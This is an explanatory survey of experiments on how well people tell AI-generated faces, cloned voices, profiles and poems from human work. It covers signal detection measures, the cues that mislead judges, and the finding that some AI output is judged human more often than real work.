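# Why people mistake machine output for human work, and human work for machine output

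## The two errors and how they are measured

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Hyperrealism* that American adults judged 66% of a set of AI-generated faces to be real, but only 51% of the photographs of real people.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, speech or music after training on large collections of existing examples. Much of its output looks or reads like human work, so anyone who checks a dating profile or marks an essay may have to guess whether a person or AI made it. They can make two kinds of error. A machine-as-human error is judging something AI made to be the work of a real person, or to show one. A human-as-machine error is judging a real person, or a person's work, to be AI. Participants in the face experiment often made both errors, accepting many AI faces as real and calling 49% of the real people computer-generated. They accepted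 AI faces as human more often than real ones, a pattern researchers call AI hyperrealism when it occurs with any kind of AI output.

The two errors need to be counted separately, mainly because they harm different people. A machine-as-human error harms the person who trusts a swindler's machine-generated profile picture, while a human-as-machine error harms someone who did none of the judging, such as an illustrator who loses a contract over a false accusation. A remedy for one error can also increase the other. If a warning makes people more suspicious but no better at telling the difference, they will accept fewer fakes and reject more real work, and the overall percentage of right answers may not change.

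### From the imitation game to image generators

Tests of this kind go back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In the imitation game, which Turing (1950) described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, so he compared the machine with a human impostor rather than setting a fixed pass mark. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

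Turing only briefly discussed the opposite error, mistaking a person for a machine. He thought a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. But in Turing's own sample dialogue, the player pauses for about 30 seconds when asked to add two numbers, then gives a sum that is off by 100. An interrogator would probably take that mistake as a sign of a human, and a machine can make it on purpose.

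Rule-based chatbots such as ELIZA, from the 1960s, rarely fooled a determined questioner. Systems that learn from examples changed this, and three types matter for the experiments. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. One produces images, the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and writes by repeating that prediction.

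Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators hold five-minute chats with a real person and with GPT-4.5, a 2025 language model instructed to play a human character. The interrogators picked the model as the human 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time. Turing had expected them to be right up to 70% of the time.

When two results seem to conflict, the type and age of the generators matter. The faces in Miller's experiment came from StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and found no hyperrealism. Experiments take time to run and publish, so most of the evidence concerns models older than those in use in December 2026.

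### How experimenters put the question

The most common design shows one item at a time and asks "human or AI?", so the experimenter can count the two errors separately. In Miller's study, for example, each of the 124 participants saw 100 faces, half of them AI, and gave an answer and a confidence rating for each. The weakness of this design is that participants know to expect AI items. Ivory and colleagues point out that this ought to make them more suspicious than in daily life, where, according to truth-default theory, people assume that things are authentic until something prompts doubt. Their participants still leaned towards "real", which suggests that people lean further that way outside the laboratory. Some experiments add a third answer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) offered "Not sure", and participants who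 chose it committed neither error.

In a forced choice, the judge sees one human item and one AI item, either together or one after the other, and must pick which is human. This design is good for measuring skill because exactly one of the two items is human, so a general tendency to say "human" cannot affect the score. For the same reason, it cannot show which answer people lean toward. Every wrong pick is both errors at once, since the judge has mistaken the AI item for human work and the human item for AI output. Miller and colleagues also use the term for a task in which participants judged each item separately, so the term alone does not show which design a study used.

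The wording of a forced choice affects how accurately people choose. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories. Each pair had one answer from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. The task was sometimes to find the human's answer and sometimes the AI's. People did better when they were looking for the AI's, even though finding either answer identifies the other.

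A third approach is to collect ratings without mentioning AI. Miller and colleagues had another 610 people rate the same faces from 0 to 100, with each person judging a single quality such as symmetry or familiarity, and dropped 44 people who guessed that some faces were artificial. Such ratings capture what people notice when they are not looking for fakes, but they can't be used to count errors, because finding a computer-generated face attractive is not a mistake.

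Live conversation differs from all of these because the judge can ask for more evidence. In Turing's three-party version, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and then makes a forced choice between them. In a two-party version, the judge talks to one partner and says "human" or "machine". The outcome depends partly on the human partner, who may be dull or may not try very hard to seem human, and on whoever writes the machine's instructions.

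### Hits, false alarms and leanings

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard toolkit for such data, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas. Here, the signal the judge is trying to detect is "human". The hit rate, H, is the share of human items that the judge calls human, so 1 − H is the rate of human-as-machine errors. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of AI items that the judge calls human, which is the rate of machine-as-human errors. When half the items are AI, accuracy is ½ + (H − F)/2, and guessing gives 50%.

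Accuracy mixes two things that the theory pulls apart. Suppose every item strikes the judge as more or less human. The human items form a bell curve along that scale, the AI items form another, and the judge calls everything above some threshold "human". Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Both are in units of standard deviation, and both come straight from H and F:

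d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the items apart. For a judge with no leaning, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 to 84%. The judge leans towards "human" if c is negative and towards "AI" if it is positive.

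Take three imaginary judges, each of whom looks at 100 human and 100 AI items.

| Judge | Human items called human | AI items called human | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | 50 | 66 | 42% | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Trusting | 60 | 60 | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Suspicious | 40 | 40 | 50% | 0 | +0.25 |

The misled judge gets 50 human and 34 AI items right, 84 out of 200. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.66) is 0.41, d′ is −0.41. The trusting and the suspicious judge both score 50% and have no skill at telling the two kinds of item apart, but the trusting one lets 60 machine items through and wrongly accuses 40 people, while the suspicious one lets 40 through and wrongly accuses 60. Accuracy alone does not show this difference, which matters most to the people they judge. If AI items were rare, as they are in some settings, the suspicious judge's errors would fall almost entirely on people.

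Hyperrealism means that F is greater than H, which makes d′ negative. Miller's participants averaged −0.49, reliably below zero, and two groups of ordinary participants in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* averaged −0.49 and −0.47. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) attributed negative values to chance variation in small samples or to subjects who mix up the two answers, but neither explanation fits these results. Judges like these respond to a real difference between the two sets of faces and attach the labels the wrong way round. Reversing every answer of the misled judge in the table would raise accuracy to 58%.

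Stanislaw and Todorov also give a formula that relates a plain "human or AI?" test to a forced choice, in which the judge picks the human item from a pair. The share of right answers in the forced choice should equal Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The misled judge would pick the human item about 39% of the time. The formula and the independence of d′ from c both assume that the two bell curves are normal and equally wide, which the plain test cannot check.

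The way papers report these numbers can mislead. Miller's group percentages give a d′ of about −0.38, but the published figure is −0.49 because it is the average of each participant's own d′, and z stretches extreme scores. Papers also differ over what counts as the signal. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) treats AI as the signal, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so a negative c there means a leaning towards "AI". In Zhao's forced choice, c measures a leaning towards whichever answer came first. Ivory and colleagues report that participants judged real faces real 36.82% of the time, but that figure is a share of all answers, and only half the faces were real. Participants judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces to be real. That gives a d′ of 0.85 and a c of −0.24, which indicate a fair amount of skill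 and a clear lean towards answering "real".

A group's score can also hide differences between its members. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that most gave only a pooled share of correct answers. A pooled 50% could come from everyone guessing, or from half the people being good at the task and the other half being systematically wrong. Only individual scores can separate these cases, and few of the studies report them.

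### Why judges go wrong

Sensitivity measures how well a judge does, but not why. To explain why, researchers often use the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, illustrate it with a weather forecaster, who cannot observe tomorrow's temperature and has to infer it from today's readings. These readings are cues. Each cue has a validity, which is how closely it is related to the hidden fact, and a use, which is how heavily the judge relies on it. In an early application from 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to inkblots, and the typical psychologist's estimates correlated 0.47 with the patients' test scores.

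Judges infer who or what made an item from cues such as smooth skin, a spelling mistake or an audible breath. Relying on a cue that is unrelated to the item's origin pulls their accuracy towards chance. Accuracy falls below chance only if they read a cue the wrong way round. Miller's participants did this when they took well-proportioned faces for human, although the StyleGAN2 faces were better proportioned on average. Judges can also overlook a cue that would have helped.

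Zhao and colleagues found that a language model made the same mistake. Length was the strongest cue in their first set of answers, because GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did. As judge, GPT-4 correctly picked long answers when asked to find the AI's, but it also favoured long answers when asked to find the human's, and its d′ fell to −1.11.

The lens model also separates two explanations of failure that can look the same in judges' scores. Either no cue has any validity left, so no judge could do better than chance, or valid cues exist and the judge misreads them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple statistical model to features such as length, typos and punctuation. The model distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 93%. Human judges of the GPT-5 answers had a d′ of 0.77 when they looked for the AI and only 0.27 when they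 looked for the person. For Miller's faces, a program given only people's ratings of them sorted AI from real with 94% accuracy. In both experiments, the information was available and the judges used it poorly, at least for these generators and these materials.

However, a cue's validity can change from one model to the next. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the difference in length between human and machine answers shrank a great deal, while punctuation and typos became better guides, so a reader who had learned to distrust long answers was soon using an outdated rule. A valid cue can also mislead in individual cases. People's answers contained more typos than the models' on average, but a person who proofreads carefully will look like a machine on this cue.

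## Experiments with faces and voices

Much of the evidence for AI hyperrealism comes from one set of pictures. For *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid paired each of 400 StyleGAN2 faces with a similar photograph of a real person. The faces were White, Black, East Asian and South Asian in equal numbers. Each of 315 paid participants judged 128 of the 800 faces, one at a time, as real or synthetic. They were right 48.2% of the time, which looks like guessing.

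When Miller and colleagues reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data by race, they found that participants performed at about chance on non-White faces, which made up three quarters of the set. Participants called 50.5% of the non-White AI faces human and 51.3% of the non-White photographs. For White faces the figures were 69.5% and 52.2% (d′ = −0.59), which is about 41% accuracy. Weighted by the number of faces, the two groups average to the 48% that Nightingale and Farid reported. They had noticed that participants did worse on White faces, but they did not pursue it.

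In Miller's own experiment, which used only the White faces, participants again judged AI faces to be human more often than real ones (66% against 51%). All 124 participants were White Americans, because people tend to be better at recognising faces of their own race. The gap was wider for men's faces (70.9% against 50.8%) than for women's (60.7% against 51.4%).

Of the five faces that participants most often called human, four were AI-generated, and 93% of the people who saw the top one called it human. Of the five that they most often called AI, four were real people, including a man whom 90% of participants thought was AI-generated.

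Nightingale and Farid screened out AI faces with obvious flaws, such as a stray extra face in the background. A scammer choosing a profile picture would do the same, so the screening is realistic, but the figures apply only to StyleGAN2's better output.

### Which cues misled people

To explain the error, Miller and colleagues needed to know how the AI faces differed from the photographs and which differences people were reacting to. They used scores from the 610 people who had rated the same faces without knowing that any were artificial. The scores ran from 0 to 100 and covered 14 attributes: four from a theory of face perception, nine from what the first group said they had looked at, and apparent age.

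The AI faces averaged 71 for facial proportion and the photographs of real faces 50, so a well-proportioned face was probably AI. On the standardised scale of the lens model, where 0 means no link, this validity is −0.81; the minus sign means that real faces scored lower. To measure how judges used the cue, the researchers compared each face's ratings with the share of the 124 judges who had called it human. With the other 13 attributes held constant, well-proportioned faces drew more "human" answers, a use of +0.58. Multiplying validity by use gives −0.47, which is how far this cue pushed people in the wrong direction.

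The same calculation for every attribute shows which useful cues misled people, which helped them and which they ignored. The scores below are averages from the supplement to the paper by Miller and colleagues.

| Attribute | AI faces | Photographs | How judges used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | 71 | 50 | Wrong way round |
| Familiar | 31 | 22 | Wrong way round |
| Memorable | 44 | 55 | Wrong way round |
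| Attractive | 57 | 42 | Correctly |
| Symmetrical | 67 | 51 | Correctly |
| Consistent lighting and shadow | 63 | 47 | Correctly |
| Distinctive | 40 | 53 | Hardly at all |
| Good picture quality | 73 | 62 | Hardly at all |
| Expressive | 48 | 56 | Hardly at all |

Judges were right to suspect very attractive or very symmetrical faces. But they also took familiar, forgettable, well-proportioned faces for real ones, when those qualities pointed to a machine-made face. This mistake had the larger effect, since the cues they misread add up to −0.67, compared with +0.37 for the cues they read correctly.

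Smooth skin was one of the cues that judges relied on most when they answered "AI". But raters saw little difference between the skin of the AI faces (65) and that of the real people (61), so the cue was nearly useless and would have led judges to mistake some real people with clear skin for AI.

The gap between AI and real faces is −0.41 on the model's scale, and −0.22 remains after accounting for all 14 attributes. On these figures, slightly more than half of the gap came from something that nobody had rated. Miller and colleagues write that the attributes explain most of the hyperrealism effect, but the attributes explain most of the variation in how human the individual faces looked (62%), not most of the gap between AI and real faces. The analysis is also correlational, because the researchers did not alter a face's proportions to see whether people's answers changed.

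The ratings held enough information for a program to tell AI-generated faces from real ones with 94% accuracy. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The best of the 124 human judges reached 80%.

### Face-space and the training pictures

Miller and colleagues use face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine set out in 1991, to explain why a generator would produce faces that people find well proportioned, familiar and easy to forget. In this theory, people mentally place each face in a space with many dimensions, according to how it differs from an average face at the centre. The dimensions are unknown. Most faces are fairly ordinary, so they crowd around the centre, and distinctive faces lie further out with few neighbours.

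A face close to the average resembles many others, so people easily confuse it with them and forget it. The resemblance also makes it seem familiar, and it tends to look attractive. A distinctive face is easier to remember.

If a generator produces mainly typical faces, people would find them as familiar as ordinary real faces, and might take that familiarity as a sign that the person exists. There is some reason to expect this of a GAN. Its generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the pictures come out best for the kinds of face it saw most often in training. StyleGAN2 learned from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a large collection of photographs from Flickr. Miller and colleagues classified a random sample of 1,046 of these photographs by eye, and about 69% showed White people. StyleGAN2 should therefore have learned what is typical of White faces better than what is typical of other faces.

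Raters found the White AI faces less distinctive, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the photographs, as the theory predicts for faces near the centre. But the link between training data and race is an inference. Nobody in Miller's study rated the non-White faces, so it offers no evidence that those were less average. Miller and colleagues proposed testing the link by comparing a GAN trained on equal numbers of each race with GANs trained on each group separately.

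The same reasoning may apply to fame. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), researchers who tested ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities suggested that it would do best with the most famous people, because their photographs are presumably the most common in its training data. This is also a conjecture, because the researchers did not know what that data contained.

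### Other faces and other generators

If hyperrealism depends on the tendencies of a particular generator, other generators may not produce it. Ivory and colleagues showed 172 people, aged 18 to 30, 20 Adobe Firefly faces and 20 photographs of real faces for 2.75 seconds each. Both sets included Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. Participants got 65.5% right. They rated the AI faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, 3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale.

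That last result fits Miller's theory quite well, since people did not see these AI faces as average and there was no hyperrealism. But the experiment cannot settle the cause, because it used a different generator from Miller's, most of the faces were not White, and about half of the participants were Black. Ivory and colleagues suggest that hyperrealism may occur only when the faces resemble the kinds of people an observer is used to seeing. There is slight evidence against this in Miller's reanalysis, where White and non-White participants did not differ reliably in how they judged the White faces, although the comparison groups all non-White participants together.

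*AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, from Lancaster University, describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the generator. The psychologist Alexis McGuire and colleagues showed the same 169 people a mixture of photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. Overall accuracy was 58.4%, and the diffusion faces looked less real to participants than the faces from the older GAN.

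People can trust a face more even when they find it less convincing as a real one. When McGuire's team asked a new group to rate trustworthiness from one to seven, photographs averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70. Nightingale and Farid also found that people trusted GAN faces more than real ones. McGuire suggests that people may judge realism and trustworthiness through separate psychological mechanisms. If so, experiments that test only whether people can tell human faces from AI ones miss part of what makes a fake profile picture effective.

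The most direct test of the averageness account uses McGuire's data. In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness in Synthetic Faces*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) took 1,200 faces, divided equally among photographs, StyleGAN2 images and Firefly images. They used software to locate 478 landmarks on each face, built an average real face for each combination of sex and race, and measured how far each face was from its group's average.

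Both kinds of AI face were closer to the average than the photographs were, so the generators favour typical shapes. But averageness did not predict accuracy. Ivory and Nightingale found no reliable tendency in any of their groups for more average AI faces to fool more people.

That result is a real problem for the account, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers tested each combination of source, sex and race separately, and with only 50 faces in each group, they could easily have missed a weak relation. For StyleGAN2 faces, all eight trends ran in the direction that Miller's theory predicts, which would be unlikely if there were no relation. Accuracy fell by one to five percentage points for each standard deviation of averageness. But an effect of that size is probably too small to explain a 17-point gap between AI faces and photographs.

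Averageness can be measured in different ways. Landmarks capture the shape of a face and the position of its features, but not the texture or colour of its skin. Firefly faces were more average than photographs by this measure, yet Ivory's participants had found a selection of them more distinctive. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, measured averageness with neural networks built to recognise people, and again found AI faces more average. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, tended to correctly identify the more average faces as AI, but ordinary viewers did not. This agrees with Miller's finding that averageness is a valid cue that most people don't use.

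Using White faces is not enough to produce the effect either. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) used only White faces, with the AI ones taken from the website Generated Photos. Its 54 participants classified about 65% of both the AI faces and the photographs correctly and did not favour either answer. But the conditions were unusual, because the researchers had cropped every picture to a grey oval without hair or outline, and participants were seeing each face for the third time when they classified it.

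Earlier in the same session, participants had taken a surprise memory test. Each trial showed a face they had seen beside a new one, and they had to pick the one they had seen. When both faces were AI-generated they were right 65.5% of the time, and when both were real, 74.8%. Face-space theory predicts that order, and it fits Miller's finding that raters judged AI faces less memorable. Overall, though, participants correctly remembered 72.9% of the AI faces and 66.6% of the real ones, because of the pairs that mixed the two types. In mixed pairs they were right 79.8% of the time if they had seen the AI face and only 58.2% if they had seen the real one. They picked the AI face about 61% of the time, although it was the right answer only half the time. AI faces seemed familiar even to people who had never seen them, and Miller's raters had also scored them as more familiar.

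Hyperrealism has appeared most clearly with White faces from GANs, after researchers had removed the visibly flawed ones. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), ordinary viewers made the same error with GAN faces to almost the same degree. Hyperrealism did not appear with StyleGAN2's non-White faces or with faces from Firefly or Generated Photos. Mistaking generated faces for real ones is far more common than hyperrealism. Ivory's participants, for example, still accepted about 43% of the Firefly faces as real.

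### Cloned voices

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of their speech. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes a call that an estimated tens of thousands of American voters received in January 2024. The call used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician made the audio for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, which sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The main experiments on voices also used ElevenLabs software.

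Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether voices show the effect that Miller had found in faces. They took recordings of 40 people reading a sentence aloud and made two sets of 40 AI voices. The voices in one set were generic, each matched to a real speaker only in sex and accent. The voices in the other set were clones, each made from about four minutes of a speaker's recordings.

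Fifty British listeners heard the real voices mixed with the generic AI voices and called 81% of the real voices and 41% of the generic ones human. Another fifty heard the same real voices mixed with the clones and called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Their d′ of 0.10 was not reliably different from zero, so they could not tell clones from people. They also did not call the clones human more often than the real voices. A few clones did sound more real than the person they imitated, but the evidence for each was one short clip.

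Both experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners wrongly rejected 38% of the real speakers when the fakes were good and 19% when they were poor. Better fakes had made people more likely to mistake human voices for machine output. In a third experiment, fifty new listeners heard all 120 voices together. They accepted 72% of the real voices, a share between those of the first two experiments, as well as 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices. Lavan and colleagues think that something similar may explain why Miller's participants accepted only half of the photographs.

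Barrington and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with voice clones of 220 Americans. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without knowing that some clips were AI. The typical listener said "same person" for all the pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of the pairs of a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices.

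A further 300 listeners heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. That is modest, but well above what Lavan found with the same cloning service. The most likely reason is a difference in the recordings. Lavan's speakers were all reading, and her team removed breaths, background noise and long silences from every clip, real and cloned. Barrington's clips included unscripted answers to questions, and the researchers left in the breaths, noise and silences.

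Listeners seemed to recognize real people more easily when the speech was spontaneous. Six recordings of real speakers convinced every listener who heard them that the voice was human. Five of the six speakers were talking without a script, and the recordings contained mouth clicks, "um"s and background noise. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. Accuracy was also higher for longer clips, but the unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers could not cleanly separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions and keeping the person talking.

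### What listeners listen for

Barrington's listeners most often mentioned inflection (the rise and fall of the voice) when asked how they had decided, followed by breathing and background noise. Background noise was a poor guide, since its level made no significant difference to their performance and a real phone call can have any amount of it.

Ivory and colleagues tested which of these cues worked by playing 20 of Lavan's real voices and 20 of the clones to each of 172 participants. Participants judged 56% of the real voices and 49% of the clones to be human, an overall accuracy of 54%. Those who said they had relied on inflection were more likely to answer "human" but no more accurate, while those who said they had relied on breathing were slightly more accurate. Ivory and colleagues conclude that people rely on inflection although breathing is the better cue. People may still take a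 lively voice to be human because old text-to-speech systems sounded flat and mechanical.

The point about inflection is plausible, but the evidence for breathing as a cue is thin. Ivory's team tested eight cues, and a result like the one for breathing (p = 0.016) turns up fairly often by chance across eight tests. The team also used clips from which Lavan's team had removed the breaths, so it isn't clear what the successful listeners were hearing. In Barrington's experiment, which kept the speakers' breaths, the worst fifth of listeners mentioned breathing as often as inflection, while the best fifth favoured inflection and paid more attention to the pace of speech. People trying to detect a cloned voice on the phone therefore have little reason to rely on breathing.

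Listeners may pick up other differences without being able to use them. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief training session changed how people's brains responded to AI speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

In Ivory's study, participants who said they had relied on smooth skin to judge faces did better, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger than for breathing as a cue in voices. Smooth skin had been nearly useless as a cue for Miller's StyleGAN2 faces, so its value seems to depend on which generator made the picture.

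### Confidence without skill

People who mistake an AI face for a real one may check further if they are unsure, but in Miller's study the participants who made this mistake more often tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.39). Confidence also went with somewhat fewer mistakes on photographs (−0.24). Both results suggest that more confident participants were more likely to answer "human" to any face, since that answer is wrong for an AI face and right for a photograph.

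Miller and colleagues also calculated meta-d′, a measure of how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A negative score means the person is more confident when wrong. Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of participants, and about half of all participants had both a negative meta-d′ and a negative d′, meaning they tended to misread the faces and were more confident when they did. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate themselves.

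Whether confidence tracked accuracy also depended on the material. With Firefly faces, Ivory's participants were more confident when they were right. If one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random from the same participant, the right one would have the higher confidence about 59% of the time, where 50% means no insight. For voices the figure was 48%, so confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sulimani's participants rated their confidence once, at the end, and it had no significant relation to how well they had done.

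Ivory's study is unusual in testing the same people on faces and voices. Their confidence carried over almost completely, so people who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices. Average confidence was about the same for both (3.74 and 3.79 out of 5), even though accuracy dropped from 65% on faces to 54% on voices. Skill, measured by d′, hardly carried over. A person's d′ on faces accounted for only 2% of the variation in d′ on voices, and the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

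This does not prove that the two skills are unrelated. More than a third of participants scored at or below chance on the voices, and a test on which most people are close to guessing cannot correlate strongly with anything. But the result gives no reason to assume that the skill transfers. Ivory and colleagues conclude that an expert witness who has shown they can identify fake images should not, on that basis, testify in court about fake audio.

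## Experiments with written text

Readers can judge a written text only by its wording and content. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions. The AI texts came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models from 2019 and 2020, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The study still matters because it identified which features of a text swayed readers and whether those features helped to tell AI texts from human ones.

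### Profiles by GPT-2 and GPT-3

The self-descriptions came from websites where people decide whether to trust a stranger. Jakesch and colleagues collected 28,890 host profiles from Airbnb, 37,450 freelancers' profiles from Guru.com and 59,940 dating essays from OkCupid. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on these texts so that the AI profiles would read like real ones from the same site. GPT-2 wrote the hosts' profiles and GPT-3 wrote the others.

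In the three main experiments, each participant judged 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, and typically spent about 14 seconds on each. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 52% in all three. In the dating experiment, half the participants could earn a $3 bonus, more than double their basic pay, by getting at least 9 of 12 right. They scored 51.6%, and the others 51.4%. In the freelancer experiment, half the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Those participants scored 51.2%, and the others 50.3%.

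These percentages depend partly on how Jakesch and colleagues counted the answers. Participants used a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written", and the researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion of AI. Some of the apparent suspicion of real people was therefore only indecision, although an analysis using the whole scale gave similar results.

Participants agreed with each other slightly but reliably more than chance would predict, so they were not simply guessing. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.07. If readers lean the same way on the same profile and are still right only half the time, they probably share beliefs about AI writing that do not help them tell it from human writing.

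To find out what those beliefs were, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their answers. Participants mentioned content in 40% of the explanations, often because a reference to family or a life experience had suggested a human author. They mentioned grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. People's accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable, so Jakesch and colleagues also measured about 180 features of the profiles, most of them with software. For three features, they paid 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then selected 15 features and fitted two statistical models, one to predict when readers suspected AI and the other to predict which profiles were AI-generated.

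The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with AI, and a ratio below 1 means it was associated with a human writer.

| Feature of the profile | Readers suspected AI | Profile really was AI | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 | Helped |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 | Helped |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Misled |
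| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Misled |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Misled |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Misled |
| Family words | 0.91 | No reliable difference | No use |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | No reliable difference | No use |
| Greater length | 0.90 | No reliable difference | No use |

Readers were right to suspect repetition, but they gave it too little weight. Repetition raised the odds that a profile was AI-generated by 47%, but raised the odds that readers suspected AI by only 8%. Readers also took grammatical problems as a sign of poor software, but the 1,300 raters found such problems in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the AI ones, so a profile with mistakes was more likely to be human.

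Participants were right 51.7% of the time. A simple rule that labeled a profile AI-generated whenever at least a third of its raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that usable cues existed but misleading ones cancelled them out. I would put it a little more weakly. The rule pools the opinions of two or three people, which gives it an advantage over a single reader, and its accuracy was still low, so the valid cues were weak.

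The other three experiments tested whether someone could exploit readers' beliefs. The researchers generated a large number of profiles and used their models of readers' answers to select the 20% most likely to pass as human. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, against 51.7% of the real ones and 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles. The sensitivity (d′) between the selected and real profiles was about −0.36, close to the figure for Miller's faces calculated the same way. Filtering was enough to produce AI hyperrealism without any improvement in the language models, and in the freelancer setting it raised the share of "human" answers to 71%.

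Jakesch and colleagues suggest giving AI systems an "AI accent", a dialect that readers would recognise as a machine's.

### Poems in the style of ten poets

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found hyperrealism in AI-generated poems that nobody had selected for quality. They chose five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978). For each poet, they also asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for "a short poem in the style of" that poet and kept the first five results. Each of 1,634 Americans read the ten poems for one poet and judged whether a person or AI had written each one.

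Readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or by ChatGPT in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements. That is only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, but with so many judgements the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The five poems that readers least often called human were all by real poets, and four of the five they most often called human were by ChatGPT. These readers agreed with one another much less (kappa 0.005) than Jakesch's had, so much of this was guesswork, with a slight shared tendency towards the wrong answer.

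Porter and Machery's explanation is that people expect AI poems to be worse than human ones. Inexperienced readers like ChatGPT's poems because they are easy to follow, so they conclude that a person wrote them. When a T.S. Eliot poem confuses the same readers, they mistake its difficulty for incoherence and conclude that a machine wrote it. Readers' comments fit this account, since some version of "doesn't make sense" appeared in 144 explanations about human poems and 29 about AI ones.

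In a second experiment, another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five human and five AI, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that all the poems were by human poets, told another that all were by AI, and told the third nothing. On a seven-point scale, the group that believed the poems were by AI rated their overall quality about 0.8 lower than the group that believed they were by humans. The poems actually written by AI scored about 1.0 higher than the human poems, and each of the five received a higher overall quality rating than every human poem.

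The third group also guessed who had written each poem, and again they called the AI poems human more often than the human ones. When Porter and Machery controlled for these readers' ratings, the error disappeared, as expected if liking a poem leads people to think a human wrote it. But the experiment can't separate this effect from the reverse. Some readers may have decided on the author first and rated the poem accordingly, since the first two groups' results show that believing a poem to be human raises its ratings.

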